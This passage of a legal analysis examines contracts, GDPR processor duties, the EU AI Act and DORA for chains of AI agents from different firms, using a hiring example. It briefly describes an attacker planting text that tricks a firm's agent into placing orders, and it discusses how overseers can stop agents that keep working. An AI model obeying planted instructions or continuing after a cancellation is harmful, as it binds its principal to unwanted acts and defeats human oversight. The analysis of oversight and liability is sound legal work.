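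The same point may matter for Muse. Meta says Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, whereas the Assistant runs in a browser on the user's computer. If Meta's machines contact Amazon's directly, Meta cannot rely on the fact that was central to Perplexity's defence.

In most cases, the receiving firm shouldn't need a hacking law to keep out another company's agent. It controls the server, knows from the credentials which company is calling, and can state in its terms which agents it accepts and for what. A court order would matter mainly if an agent it had blocked came back under another name.

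### Who is bound by an agent's request

Suppose company A's agent asks company B to check an applicant's background for €50, and B accepts. Nobody at either company has read the order. B will want to know whether A owes the money.

Under UETA, two "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review, can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or the terms. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. B can prove this in any manner, such as by showing that a reliable security procedure identified A. The official commentary treats a program as a tool whose actions are those of the person who uses it. The Ninth Circuit also called the Assistant a tool, though it was interpreting a different kind of law. A would therefore owe the €50.

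UETA's official commentary says that programs might one day act autonomously, "not just automatically", and leaves it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, when people were already anticipating AI agents. It covers automated systems used to form or perform contracts. Under its text, a court cannot deny a contract legal effect solely because no person reviewed what the system did. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the country can change it or leave parts out.

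Under its attribution rule, any procedure the parties have agreed on for deciding whose act an automated action is applies between them. If they haven't agreed on one, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A uses the hiring agent to order background checks, so the order is A's, even if A bought the agent from a vendor that rents the model from someone else. A may have a claim against the vendor if the agent is defective, but B can bill A without first working out which company caused the fault.

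When B's agent asks C's agent to examine the certificate, that request is likewise B's act. C can therefore bill B but not A, unless A gave B authority to make contracts on A's behalf.

If an attacker steals A's credentials and orders checks with its own software, the order isn't A's under either text, because A did not use that software. A may still have trouble persuading B, whose logs will contain a valid credential. If an attacker instead plants text that tricks A's real agent into ordering, the order would probably count as A's, because A was using that agent. A would then have to rely on the rules about mistakes or fraud, and an AP2 mandate could help it show that the agent had exceeded its limits.

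### Errors and unexpected orders

Suppose a recruiter at firm A wants checks on four shortlisted applicants, but her agent misreads the list and orders checks on all 400 applicants. The bill is €20,000 instead of €200.

Under the UNCITRAL text, company A can't disown an order its agent placed with company B merely because the outcome was unexpected. A separate article may still prevent B from relying on the order if A could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and B knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that A did not expect it. If A had ordered between three and six checks every week for a year, a sudden order for 400 ought to have looked odd to B. B would have had little reason to doubt the same order from a new customer.

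Company A might fail on the other condition, that the error was unforeseeable, if its agent had made a similar mistake in testing or the vendor had warned that the agent sometimes misread long lists. A company that tests its agent thoroughly and keeps the results will therefore find it easier to show that an error was unforeseeable.

UETA has narrower rules on errors. If two companies agree on a security procedure for detecting transmission errors and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. A and B could agree, for instance, that any order for more than ten checks needs a confirmation code. But this rule covers only errors in transmission, and A's agent made no error in sending its order.

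Under another UETA rule, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a company's software, such as typing 400 instead of 4, can cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also notify the company promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The rule covers only errors by individuals, so a company whose agent made the error would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which in the United States can release a party if the other side had reason to know of the error.

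Under both texts, much depends on what B knew or should have known, a test that is hard to apply when B's agent handled the order alone. The nearest precedent is a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned trading programs much simpler than AI agents. B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange led B2C2's software to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

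Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. The majority of the Court of Appeal considered what the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew, because the program could do only what he had written it to do. He had set an extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out, but the court didn't find that he had done so to exploit other people's mistakes, and B2C2 won. One judge dissented, reasoning that anyone who saw the trades would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

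The majority's method suits a program with fixed rules. But the developers of B's agent may have no idea how it will respond to an order for 400 checks, so a court would learn little from what they knew when they built it. The dissenting judge's approach would be easier to use, since a court could ask what a sensible person at B would have thought on seeing the order. The test in the UNCITRAL text is similar, since it depends on what B could reasonably be expected to have known.

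### What B owes A as a data processor

Accepting the request also gives B the applicant's personal data. If A is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and B's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. If A decides what to check and B only carries out the checks, A is the controller and B is its processor.

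Article 28 then requires a contract between them. B may use the data only on A's documented instructions. B must also keep the data secure, give A the information it needs to verify compliance, allow audits, and delete or return the data at the end of the service, as A chooses. A2A doesn't let the recruiter see what B's agent is doing, but A could use these rights to find out what the agent did with an applicant's file. An audit takes days or weeks, though, so it won't show her what is happening now.

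B also needs A's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as C. A can authorise C by name or give B general permission to use other processors. If the permission is general, B must tell A about each planned addition or replacement so that A can object. B's contract with C must impose the same data protection duties that B owes A. If C fails in those duties, B "shall remain fully liable" to A.

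If C leaves the scan of the degree certificate on an open server, A can claim its loss from B, although B did nothing wrong and may not have known how C stored its files. B would then have to recover the money from C. Under Article 82, the applicant can claim full compensation directly from any controller or processor that is responsible for the damage, and those companies can divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

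Model suppliers may be part of the chain too. If B's agent sends the CV to a model that another company hosts, that company is normally also processing the applicant's data on A's behalf, and B needs A's authorisation to use it. Switching automatically to another supplier's model during an outage would add a processor, but B needs no new permission if A has already accepted that supplier.

### When B's agent picks C while it works

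Article 28 suits a company that chooses its suppliers through a purchasing department, but B's agent may choose C within a minute. Suppose B's contract gives A 30 days to object to a new processor. If the agent sends the scan to C as soon as it finds C's Agent Card, B breaks both the contract and Article 28, even if C turns out to be an excellent processor.

Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, makes it even harder for B's agent to choose a supplier instantly. In its guidelines on controllers and processors (2020, finalised in 2021), the board expects B to draw A's attention to each change, so publishing a list that A could look up isn't enough. In an opinion from October 2024, the board added that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all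 times. A can't do that if B's agent finds a new supplier for each certificate.

B also needs a contract with C before the scan leaves its system. The GDPR accepts electronic contracts, so the agents could form one, but its terms would have to match what B has promised A. If B's agent accepts C's standard terms, and these allow C to keep scans to improve its software, B can't keep its promise to delete them. If C is outside the European Economic Area, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply, and an agent comparing Agent Cards may not know where C stores its data.

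The simplest solution is an approved list. B's staff vet five document-checking companies, sign contracts with them and notify A. Once the objection period has passed, B's agent can choose the cheapest or quickest of the five and send it the scan within a minute. The agent can't use a better company that appeared last week, because it isn't on the list yet.

B's agent could also pause the task and ask A to approve C by name. Under the board's guidelines, A's silence counts as a refusal if C needs specific authorisation, but under a general authorisation, silence until the deadline can count as consent. The recruiter may not be the right person to ask, because A must use only processors that offer sufficient data protection guarantees, and judging that takes more than reading C's card, which C wrote itself. If A's agent answered the request automatically, A would have formally consented without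 anyone at either company having examined C.

### If B is a controller in its own right

B's role depends on what it does, even if its contract calls it a processor. A background-check company that decides for itself which sources to consult, keeps results in its own database and reuses them for other employers is probably a controller for at least some of that work. In one of the board's examples, a recruitment firm searches both an employer's applications and its own database for candidates. The board treats the two companies as joint controllers of the search, so they must agree who handles which duties.

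If B is a separate controller, C becomes B's processor, and A has no right under Article 28 to approve or object to C, audit B or give B instructions. B can no longer rely on A's instructions to justify using the applicant's data, so it needs its own legal basis. It also has to tell her that it holds the data and why, and respond if she objects or asks for deletion.

| | B is A's processor | B is a separate controller |
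|---|---|---|
| May B choose C alone? | No, it needs A's authorisation | Yes |
| Whose instructions bind B? | A's | Nobody's, except as a contract provides |
| Who answers to A if C fails? | B, under Article 28 | B, if their contract makes it responsible |
| Who must inform the applicant? | A | A and B, each for its own use |

If B is a controller rather than a processor, it owes duties directly to the applicant, but the recruiter loses legal control over the work. Suppose the applicant asks that nobody contact her present employer, A passes this on, and B emails her manager anyway. If B is a processor, it has broken A's instructions. If B is a controller, the applicant can complain about B directly, but A may have only a contract claim.

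### Whether B must stop when A asks

An A2A cancellation does not by itself create a legal duty to stop work. Contract law may not create one either, unless A and B have agreed that A can stop the work. In the United States, a company that continues after its customer cancels may just not get paid for the extra work. In the classic case, *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge* (1929), a North Carolina county told a contractor to stop building a bridge, but the contractor finished it and sued for the price. The court held that the contractor could not recover the cost of work it did after the notice.

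British law can be less helpful to the customer. In *White and Carter v McGregor* (1962), a Scottish garage cancelled an advertising contract on the day it was made. The advertising company displayed the adverts for three years anyway and recovered the full price. Later courts have refused such claims where the supplier had no legitimate interest in continuing or needed the customer's cooperation. However, B does not need A's cooperation to email former employers. Both cases were about money, and neither would have let A stop the work in time.

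The GDPR gives A a stronger right if B is its processor. B may use personal data only on A's documented instructions, so it has to stop when A withdraws them, unless EU or national law requires it to continue. B must also have placed C under the same duties, so B has to pass on A's instruction to stop and C has to follow it, even though A2A doesn't require B's agent to forward a cancellation.

This duty covers only personal data, so it wouldn't help A stop an agent that was ordering laptops. The regulation also doesn't set a deadline for obeying a new instruction, and B could dispute whether a CancelTask request from A's agent counts as one. A can settle both points in the contract by defining a cancellation as a documented instruction and requiring B and its processors to act on it within, for example, one minute. If the stop still came late, A could seek compensation or complain to the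 regulator, but C's agent would already have written to the university.

If B is a separate controller, A's request doesn't bind it under Article 28. The applicant herself can withdraw consent if B relies on it, and in some cases she can object or demand deletion. If A deletes her data at her request, Article 19 requires A to tell each company to which it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. B then knows about the deletion, but must still decide whether it has to delete its own copy.

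### Whether B must warn A of a fault

As A's processor, B must report a personal data breach to A "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. A then has 72 hours from when it learns of the breach itself to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. B must also tell A immediately if it thinks one of A's instructions breaks data protection law.

A breach in this sense is a security failure that leads to, for example, the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. Many faults in agents aren't breaches. Suppose a software update causes C's agent to mark forged certificates as "verified" for a month. Nobody has broken into C's systems and no data has leaked, so the duty to report breaches probably doesn't apply. C could correct the software without telling B, and A would keep relying on a month of bad reports.

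Apart from what the EU AI Act may require of suppliers, a duty to warn A would then have to come from the contracts or general law. German contract law, for example, requires each party to take account of the other's interests, which can include telling it about a danger. US courts can hold a company liable if it learns that a statement it made in a business deal was wrong and lets the other side keep relying on it. But A's contract is with B, and B may not know about the fault unless C tells it. A could require B to report any fault that might have changed a result, and to get the same promise from each company it uses. A could also require B to list the affected applicants, so the recruiter can reconsider those she rejected.

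## The EU AI Act applied to a chain of firms

Data protection law governs what B and C do with the applicant's data, while the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, governs the AI systems that assess her. The Act bans a few uses of AI and attaches most of its duties to uses it classes as high-risk. A system intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, such as A's hiring agent, is normally high-risk. Firms outside the EU must also comply if they sell such systems there or if people in the EU use the output, so B and C can't avoid the Act by running their agents outside the EU.

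The Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Act attaches duties to a particular system and the firm responsible for it, but three agents from three firms contribute to the decision about this applicant.

### Why most duties wait until December 2027

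The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. EU governments gave the amendment final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

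Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A firm that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others, including one on human oversight, were still in development. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reason that the oversight standard will have to deal with agents that take many steps without approval. Until it appears, A has no official benchmark for an adequate stop.

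The Act's high-risk rules exempt systems already in use before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendment was final, give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. If A's hiring agent was in use before then, A would have to ask whether connecting it to B's agent counts as a significant change.

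### Which of the three agents are high-risk

The European Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, with many examples from recruitment. One is a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters, who may overrule it. The Commission considers the tool high-risk because recruiters rely mainly on its rankings, and the same reasoning applies to A's agent. Having a recruiter approve every shortlist doesn't exempt A from the rules, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

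In another example, which resembles B's agent, a background-check system collects records of an applicant's education, jobs, finances and online activity, then gives the employer a risk score or an alert, for instance about an unexplained gap in employment. The Commission classes this system as high-risk too. B's agent only confirms jobs and a degree. B could argue for an exemption if the agent's report only listed which employers had replied and what they confirmed, but if the report also rated the applicant's reliability, the agent would fit the example closely.

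The Act exempts an otherwise high-risk system if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work a person has already completed, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate them.

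C's agent has the best case for an exemption. In the draft, a tool that checks professional accreditations against official registers is exempt because it returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves problems to staff. C's agent also returns a short finding about a qualification, but judging whether someone has altered a scan takes more interpretation than looking up a membership number.

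C might lose the exemption anyway because its finding passes through B's report into A's ranking. Under the draft, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission extends this to agents that work together through linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An exempt component then becomes part of a high-risk system. The rule prevents a firm from dividing a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. It doesn't cover parts that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision, so the calendar service that finds interview slots should stay exempt.

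The single-system rule is awkward for C because a provider has to classify its system by its intended purpose before selling it, but B's agent can make C's agent part of a hiring system a minute after finding it. If C advertises its agent for certificates of every kind and doesn't consistently exclude hiring, the Commission will treat hiring as an intended use. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes that use. An Agent Card could be part of the evidence of intended use, because it publicly describes what C's agent does.

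The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on it ran until 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but none appears to have come out by early December.

### Who is provider, deployer or supplier

The provider of an AI system is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer is the firm that uses the system under its own authority. A built its hiring agent and uses it, so A is both. If A had bought the agent from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and A only the deployer.

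B is the provider of the background-check agent and probably its deployer too, because the agent runs on B's computers under B's instructions. In that case A is only B's customer. If B instead sold A an account in which A's staff configured and ran the checks, A would look more like a deployer of B's agent. The same question arises between B and C.

| Company | Likely role | Main duty that bears on oversight |
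|---|---|---|
| A | Provider and deployer of the hiring agent | Build in oversight and a stop; assign trained overseers |
| A's vendor, if it has one | Provider of the hiring agent, with A as deployer | Build in oversight and a stop |
| B | Provider and probably deployer of the background-check agent; supplier to A | The same duties as A for its own agent, if it is high-risk |
| C | Provider and probably deployer of the document-checking agent; supplier to B | The same duties as A for its own agent, unless it is exempt |
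| The model suppliers | Providers of general-purpose models | Tell firms that build on their models what the models can and can't do |

Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the agent. B's model supplier has to inform B about the model but doesn't have to track what B's agent does with an applicant's file.

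When C discovers a fault in its agent, its duty to B depends partly on whether B is a deployer of the agent or only a customer. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct or disable it and inform the deployers. Suppose C finds that its agent has marked forged certificates as "verified" for a month. If the agent is high-risk and B is a deployer, C has to tell B. If B only buys findings from C, or if C's agent is exempt, this duty doesn't cover B, which must rely on its contract with C. A, in turn, depends on B to pass on the warning.

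### How a firm becomes a provider of someone else's system

Under Article 25(1), a firm takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system it didn't make if it puts its own name on the system once it is already on the market. For example, if A sold its vendor's hiring agent to other employers under A's brand, A would become the provider, although A and the vendor could agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

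A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose the vendor assessed its hiring agent as a tool for comparing CVs, and A then connects it to B's agent. If the vendor's assessment allowed for outside background checks, A remains only a deployer. Otherwise A may have become responsible for the design and documentation of software it didn't write.

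The third route is to change the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose C offers its agent to landlords who check tenants' papers, and C's Agent Card excludes hiring. B's agent overlooks the exclusion and sends the applicant's certificate. B may now be the provider of a high-risk document checker, although a single request may not be enough to change a system's purpose. The original provider normally has to help the new one with information and technical access, but C wouldn't have to, because it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. B would then have a provider's duties for a system it couldn't inspect.

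All of this could happen without anyone at B noticing. The list of approved suppliers that B needs for data protection would largely prevent it, because B's staff could check each supplier's permitted uses before B's agent called that supplier.

When the European Commission published its draft in May, it was preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain. No final version of those guidelines appears to have come out by early December. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidance on substantial modification and on reporting serious incidents among the Commission's plans for 2026.

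### The written agreement between a provider and its suppliers

Article 25(4) applies when a third party supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process that is "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. The provider and the supplier must make a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For A, that could include access to B's logs and a cancellation that takes effect within a minute, neither of which A2A guarantees. B may still protect its trade secrets, so it could refuse to reveal the instructions it gives its agent.

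Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models. If B's agent uses an open-source program to read text from scans, B doesn't need an agreement with the program's developers. C couldn't use the exemption just by publishing its agent's code, because it sells the checks as a service. According to the Act's preamble, the open-source exceptions don't cover components that suppliers charge for.

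It's less clear whether an agent that A's agent calls at run time is "used or integrated" in A's system. The wording favours a broad reading, because it mentions services as well as components and because "used" would be redundant if it meant the same as "integrated". But the preamble describes things that the provider incorporates into its system, for purposes such as training a model or integrating software. A company that answers a message from the finished system doesn't fit that description well.

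B probably falls within Article 25(4), because A chose B, has a contract with it, and built its hiring agent to use B's reports in ranking applicants. The case for including C in A's system is weaker, because nobody at A chose C and A's agent never contacts it. But if B's agent is itself high-risk, B is also a provider and needs its own agreement with C, so each link would have an agreement. Unlike Article 28 of the GDPR, however, Article 25(4) doesn't require B to impose A's terms on C, and it gives A no right to object to C.

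As with the data protection contract, B would need this agreement in place before its agent used C.

The article leaves another gap if A is only a deployer. Suppose A buys its hiring agent from a vendor and connects it to B without involving the vendor. The vendor and its suppliers must make an agreement, but the vendor has no dealings with B. A and B need no agreement under Article 25(4) unless the connection has made A a provider.

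Enforcement against suppliers may also be weak. The Act's main list of duties that carry fines (up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover) includes those of providers and deployers but omits Article 25(4). If B refuses to promise access to its logs, A's practical remedy is to find another background-check company. The European Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but firms won't have to use them.

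### Whether A's stop must reach B and C

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state".

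Which agents A must be able to stop depends on what counts as A's system. If the system consists only of A's own software, a button that pauses the hiring agent is enough, even if B's agent then emails the applicant's manager. If the system includes all three agents, the recruiter needs a way to halt B's and C's agents too. CancelTask wouldn't be enough, because B's agent can fail to stop and doesn't have to forward the request to C.

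The Commission's draft gives some support to the wider reading because it treats linked agents as one system, but only for deciding whether that system is high-risk. If the same boundary applied to Article 14, A would have to build a stop mechanism into software that it can't change or even inspect. The article requires providers to build oversight measures into their own systems where technically feasible, which suggests a narrower duty.

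A pause that affects only A's agent is still hard to reconcile with the aim of Article 14, which is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights. The halt is hard to call safe if two other firms' agents are still working on the applicant's file. A reasonable middle position would require A's stop to send a cancellation for every task that A's agent has handed over, and to show the recruiter which firms have confirmed. A wouldn't have to guarantee that B obeyed. No regulator can enforce any of these readings until the high-risk duties apply.

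If B's and C's agents are high-risk, they need their own stops too. Overseers at all three firms could then halt their own firm's agent, but the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to connect the three stops.

A also has duties as a deployer under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who has to ask the IT department to pause the agent may lack the authority, and an IT administrator who doesn't understand hiring may lack the competence. A must also monitor the agent according to its instructions for use and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. This duty doesn't cover B's logs, because A doesn't control them.

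If A has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, A must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. This duty gives A no power over work that B's agent has already accepted. Nugteren adds that deployers have no standard way to specify, before buying an agent, how it should coordinate with other agents or what it should record.

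In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) doubt that people can oversee agents adequately just by watching and intervening. In their main example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she approved every message, but she might notice a harmful message too late if she reviewed only overall patterns.

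They propose that the person overseeing the agent also set rules, values and limits before it starts, including when it must stop and refer a matter to her. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the rules. They argue that this is compatible with Article 14 as an addition to her power to intervene.

A recruiter with four hundred applications a week could use such rules. One might forbid the agent to contact any employer the applicant has excluded, and another might require it to pause before sharing a certificate with an unfamiliar firm. But someone at B would have to adopt the same rules for B's agent, and the recruiter would need B's records to check whether that agent had followed them.

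### Why each firm may report only its own part

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. A could study, for example, how often applicants are removed from the shortlist because B's report lists a degree as unconfirmed. But A would find it hard to analyse C's influence if it didn't know that C was involved. According to Nugteren, providers also have no mechanism for sharing what they find.

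Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where the incident happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It generally has at most 15 days from when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, and less for deaths and for widespread or critical-infrastructure incidents. A deployer that identifies an incident must inform the provider first and then the regulator.

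Suppose C's agent doesn't recognise the seals that universities in one country use, so it marks their genuine certificates as possibly altered. B's agent reports those degrees as unconfirmed, and A's agent moves the applicants down the list. Within months, applicants from that country rarely reach a shortlist.

| Company | What it can see | What it is likely to report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Few applicants from that country reach the shortlist | Possible discrimination, without the cause |
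| B | Many unconfirmed degrees from that country | Nothing, because B doesn't see the shortlists |
| C | Many suspicious scans from that country | Nothing, because the agent seems to be catching forgeries |

A has the strongest reason to report, but only if somebody there compares shortlists by country. A may then blame its own ranking software and change it, while C's agent keeps making the same mistake for other employers. Article 73 covers incidents that a system causes indirectly, so C couldn't use the fact that A made the decision as an excuse, but C first has to learn that its findings have harmed someone.

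Reports also go to different authorities. Providers of high-risk systems report to national regulators, while suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office. If C's model and C's use of it were both partly at fault, neither authority would automatically receive the full account. Nugteren also notes that investigators struggle to identify which agent caused a failure even when they have full logs.

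Nugteren recommends that the AI Office develop procedures for joint investigations and a way for users, researchers and civil society groups to report suspected failures. The Act already lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach, and a person can ask a deployer to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects her. Those rights may help the rejected applicant challenge the decision in her own case, but she won't learn from them that the same thing happened to hundreds of others. A researcher or an advice group might notice that pattern.

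### What agents must disclose to the people they contact

Unlike the high-risk duties, the Act's main transparency rules already apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026).

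Nugteren describes the May draft of those guidelines, which confirmed that agents fall within the rule. The draft counts exchanges of actions, as well as exchanges of words, as interactions. If a provider can't reliably tell whether its agent will interact with a person or another machine, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever contact with a person is likely.

On that approach, B's agent has to identify itself as AI when it emails a former employer, because a person is likely to read the message, and so does C's agent when it writes to a university. The rule applies whether or not the agent is high-risk. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, but the amendment gave certain providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply.

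These disclosures don't reveal the chain. The applicant's manager may learn that an AI system wrote to her without learning that A asked for the check. Article 50 also doesn't require B's agent to tell A's agent that it has passed the certificate to C. From December 2027, A will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but this duty doesn't expressly require A to name B or C. Nugteren proposes that providers also disclose when several agents have contributed to an output, which would at least prompt the applicant to ask which other companies handled her application.

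### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Commission says existing definitions cover agents, so the Act's rules already apply to them, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues also see an advantage in having no special category for agents. The Act regulates systems by what they do, so legislators don't have to rewrite its definitions whenever developers change how they build software. An agent that screens CVs, for example, is high-risk because of that use, whatever its internal design. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that applying it needs much more work.

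They also think the Act sets a demanding standard. In their view, a provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. A couldn't complete the inventory if B's agent were free to pick a new document checker for each certificate. On this reading, the Act does cover open-ended chains in hiring, and it makes them very hard to run lawfully.

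Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act rests on assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a firm can define a system's limits when it goes into use, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It lost money in the first trial. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Testing the agent in one setting had therefore given Anthropic little information about how it would behave with new people.

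They also describe a problem of "many hands", in which several companies may each hold part of the responsibility but none may know enough to act on it. The Act relies heavily on providers to disclose information to the next firm in the chain. National regulators and the AI Office divide enforcement between them, which could delay intervention, and governments have trouble paying for the technical expertise that enforcement requires. Gardhouse and colleagues find the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

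Their criticism of the assumption about roles fits the hiring chain well, because the Act gives each firm duties but makes no one responsible for the whole chain. Their point about stable boundaries is weaker here, because A and B can limit their agents to approved partners and the Act gives them good reasons to do so.

Nugteren would keep the Act's framework and add to it. A provider that can foresee its agent working with other firms' agents should test how the agent behaves under conflicting instructions or alongside agents with different goals. The provider can't test every possible partner, but it should state what it hasn't tested. Nugteren also recommends that agents carry identifiers that others can verify, and that firms keep enough records to reconstruct an exchange.

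Guidance of that kind wouldn't help where no agent has a high-risk purpose. The single-system rule in the Commission's draft covers A, B and C because they all contribute to hiring. But suppose a hundred manufacturers' purchasing agents react to a rumoured shortage by ordering the same part, and each order prompts the others to order more. Buying parts isn't a high-risk use, so the Act's high-risk rules wouldn't require any of the manufacturers to assess that danger. Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider using its power to add high-risk categories, so that an agent could fall under the rules because of its autonomy and access to sensitive tools, whatever its job. Competition law or industry-specific rules might deal with some of these dangers better.

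## Financial outsourcing rules as a model for chains of agents

The AI Act gives each firm in the hiring chain its own duties but makes nobody responsible for the whole chain. Under financial regulation, by contrast, a bank that pays another company to run its computers or check its customers stays responsible to its supervisor for the work. If the supplier gets something wrong, the supervisor can hold the bank to account without first working out which company was at fault.

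For technology suppliers, the EU has written this principle into the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms, stock exchanges and most other kinds of financial firm. Under Article 28, a firm that relies on outside technology services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its legal obligations. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

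DORA requires a bank to obtain by contract the power to see and stop a supplier's work, because being responsible for that work doesn't give the bank that power.

### What the contract must contain

Suppose a lender's agent assesses online loan applications. It sends each applicant's bank statements to a fraud-check company's agent, which looks for signs of forgery. The fraud-check company uses a subcontractor whose agent analyses the documents.

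Before signing the contract, the lender must assess the risks, check that the company is suitable and decide whether the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its failure would seriously harm the lender's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. Fraud checks probably support such a function if the lender can't safely approve loans without them, and DORA then requires the contract to cover much more.

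The lender must also keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. It must report to its supervisor on new contracts at least once a year and hand over the full register on request. It must tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract that supports a critical or important function.

For a service of that kind, Article 30 requires the contract to give the lender a right to monitor the company's performance "on an ongoing basis". The contract must also give the lender, its appointed auditors and its supervisor unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. GDPR audit rights let A find out afterwards what B's agent did with a file, but the lender's right to ongoing monitoring could support a demand for live access to the fraud-check agent's records. However,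 DORA doesn't specify any particular feed or log.

The contract must also set precise performance targets and require the company to report any development that might seriously affect its ability to meet them. This partly fills a gap in the hiring chain, where C could correct a faulty agent without warning anyone. But if the targets cover only speed and availability, an agent that starts missing forged statements may still meet all of them. The lender would need a target for accuracy, such as the share of known forgeries that the agent catches in a monthly test.

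DORA also requires the lender to be able to end the contract for reasons including a serious breach, weak security at the supplier, or an arrangement that prevents the supervisor from doing its job. For critical or important functions, the lender must have a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternative suppliers and explains how to move the lender's data. The contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working.

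That last requirement follows from DORA's purpose, which is to keep financial services running through failures and attacks. An overseer with a faulty agent may instead want the service to stop. If the fraud-check agent is rejecting genuine statements, a guaranteed six months of continued service does not help the applicants it rejects. The lender could stop sending it cases during the transition, but would then need another way to check for fraud.

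### What changed for subcontractors in 2025

DORA itself has fairly few rules on subcontractors. The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function, and on what conditions. Under Article 29, the lender must also assess whether a long or complex chain would stop it from fully monitoring the work, or stop its regulator from supervising the lender.

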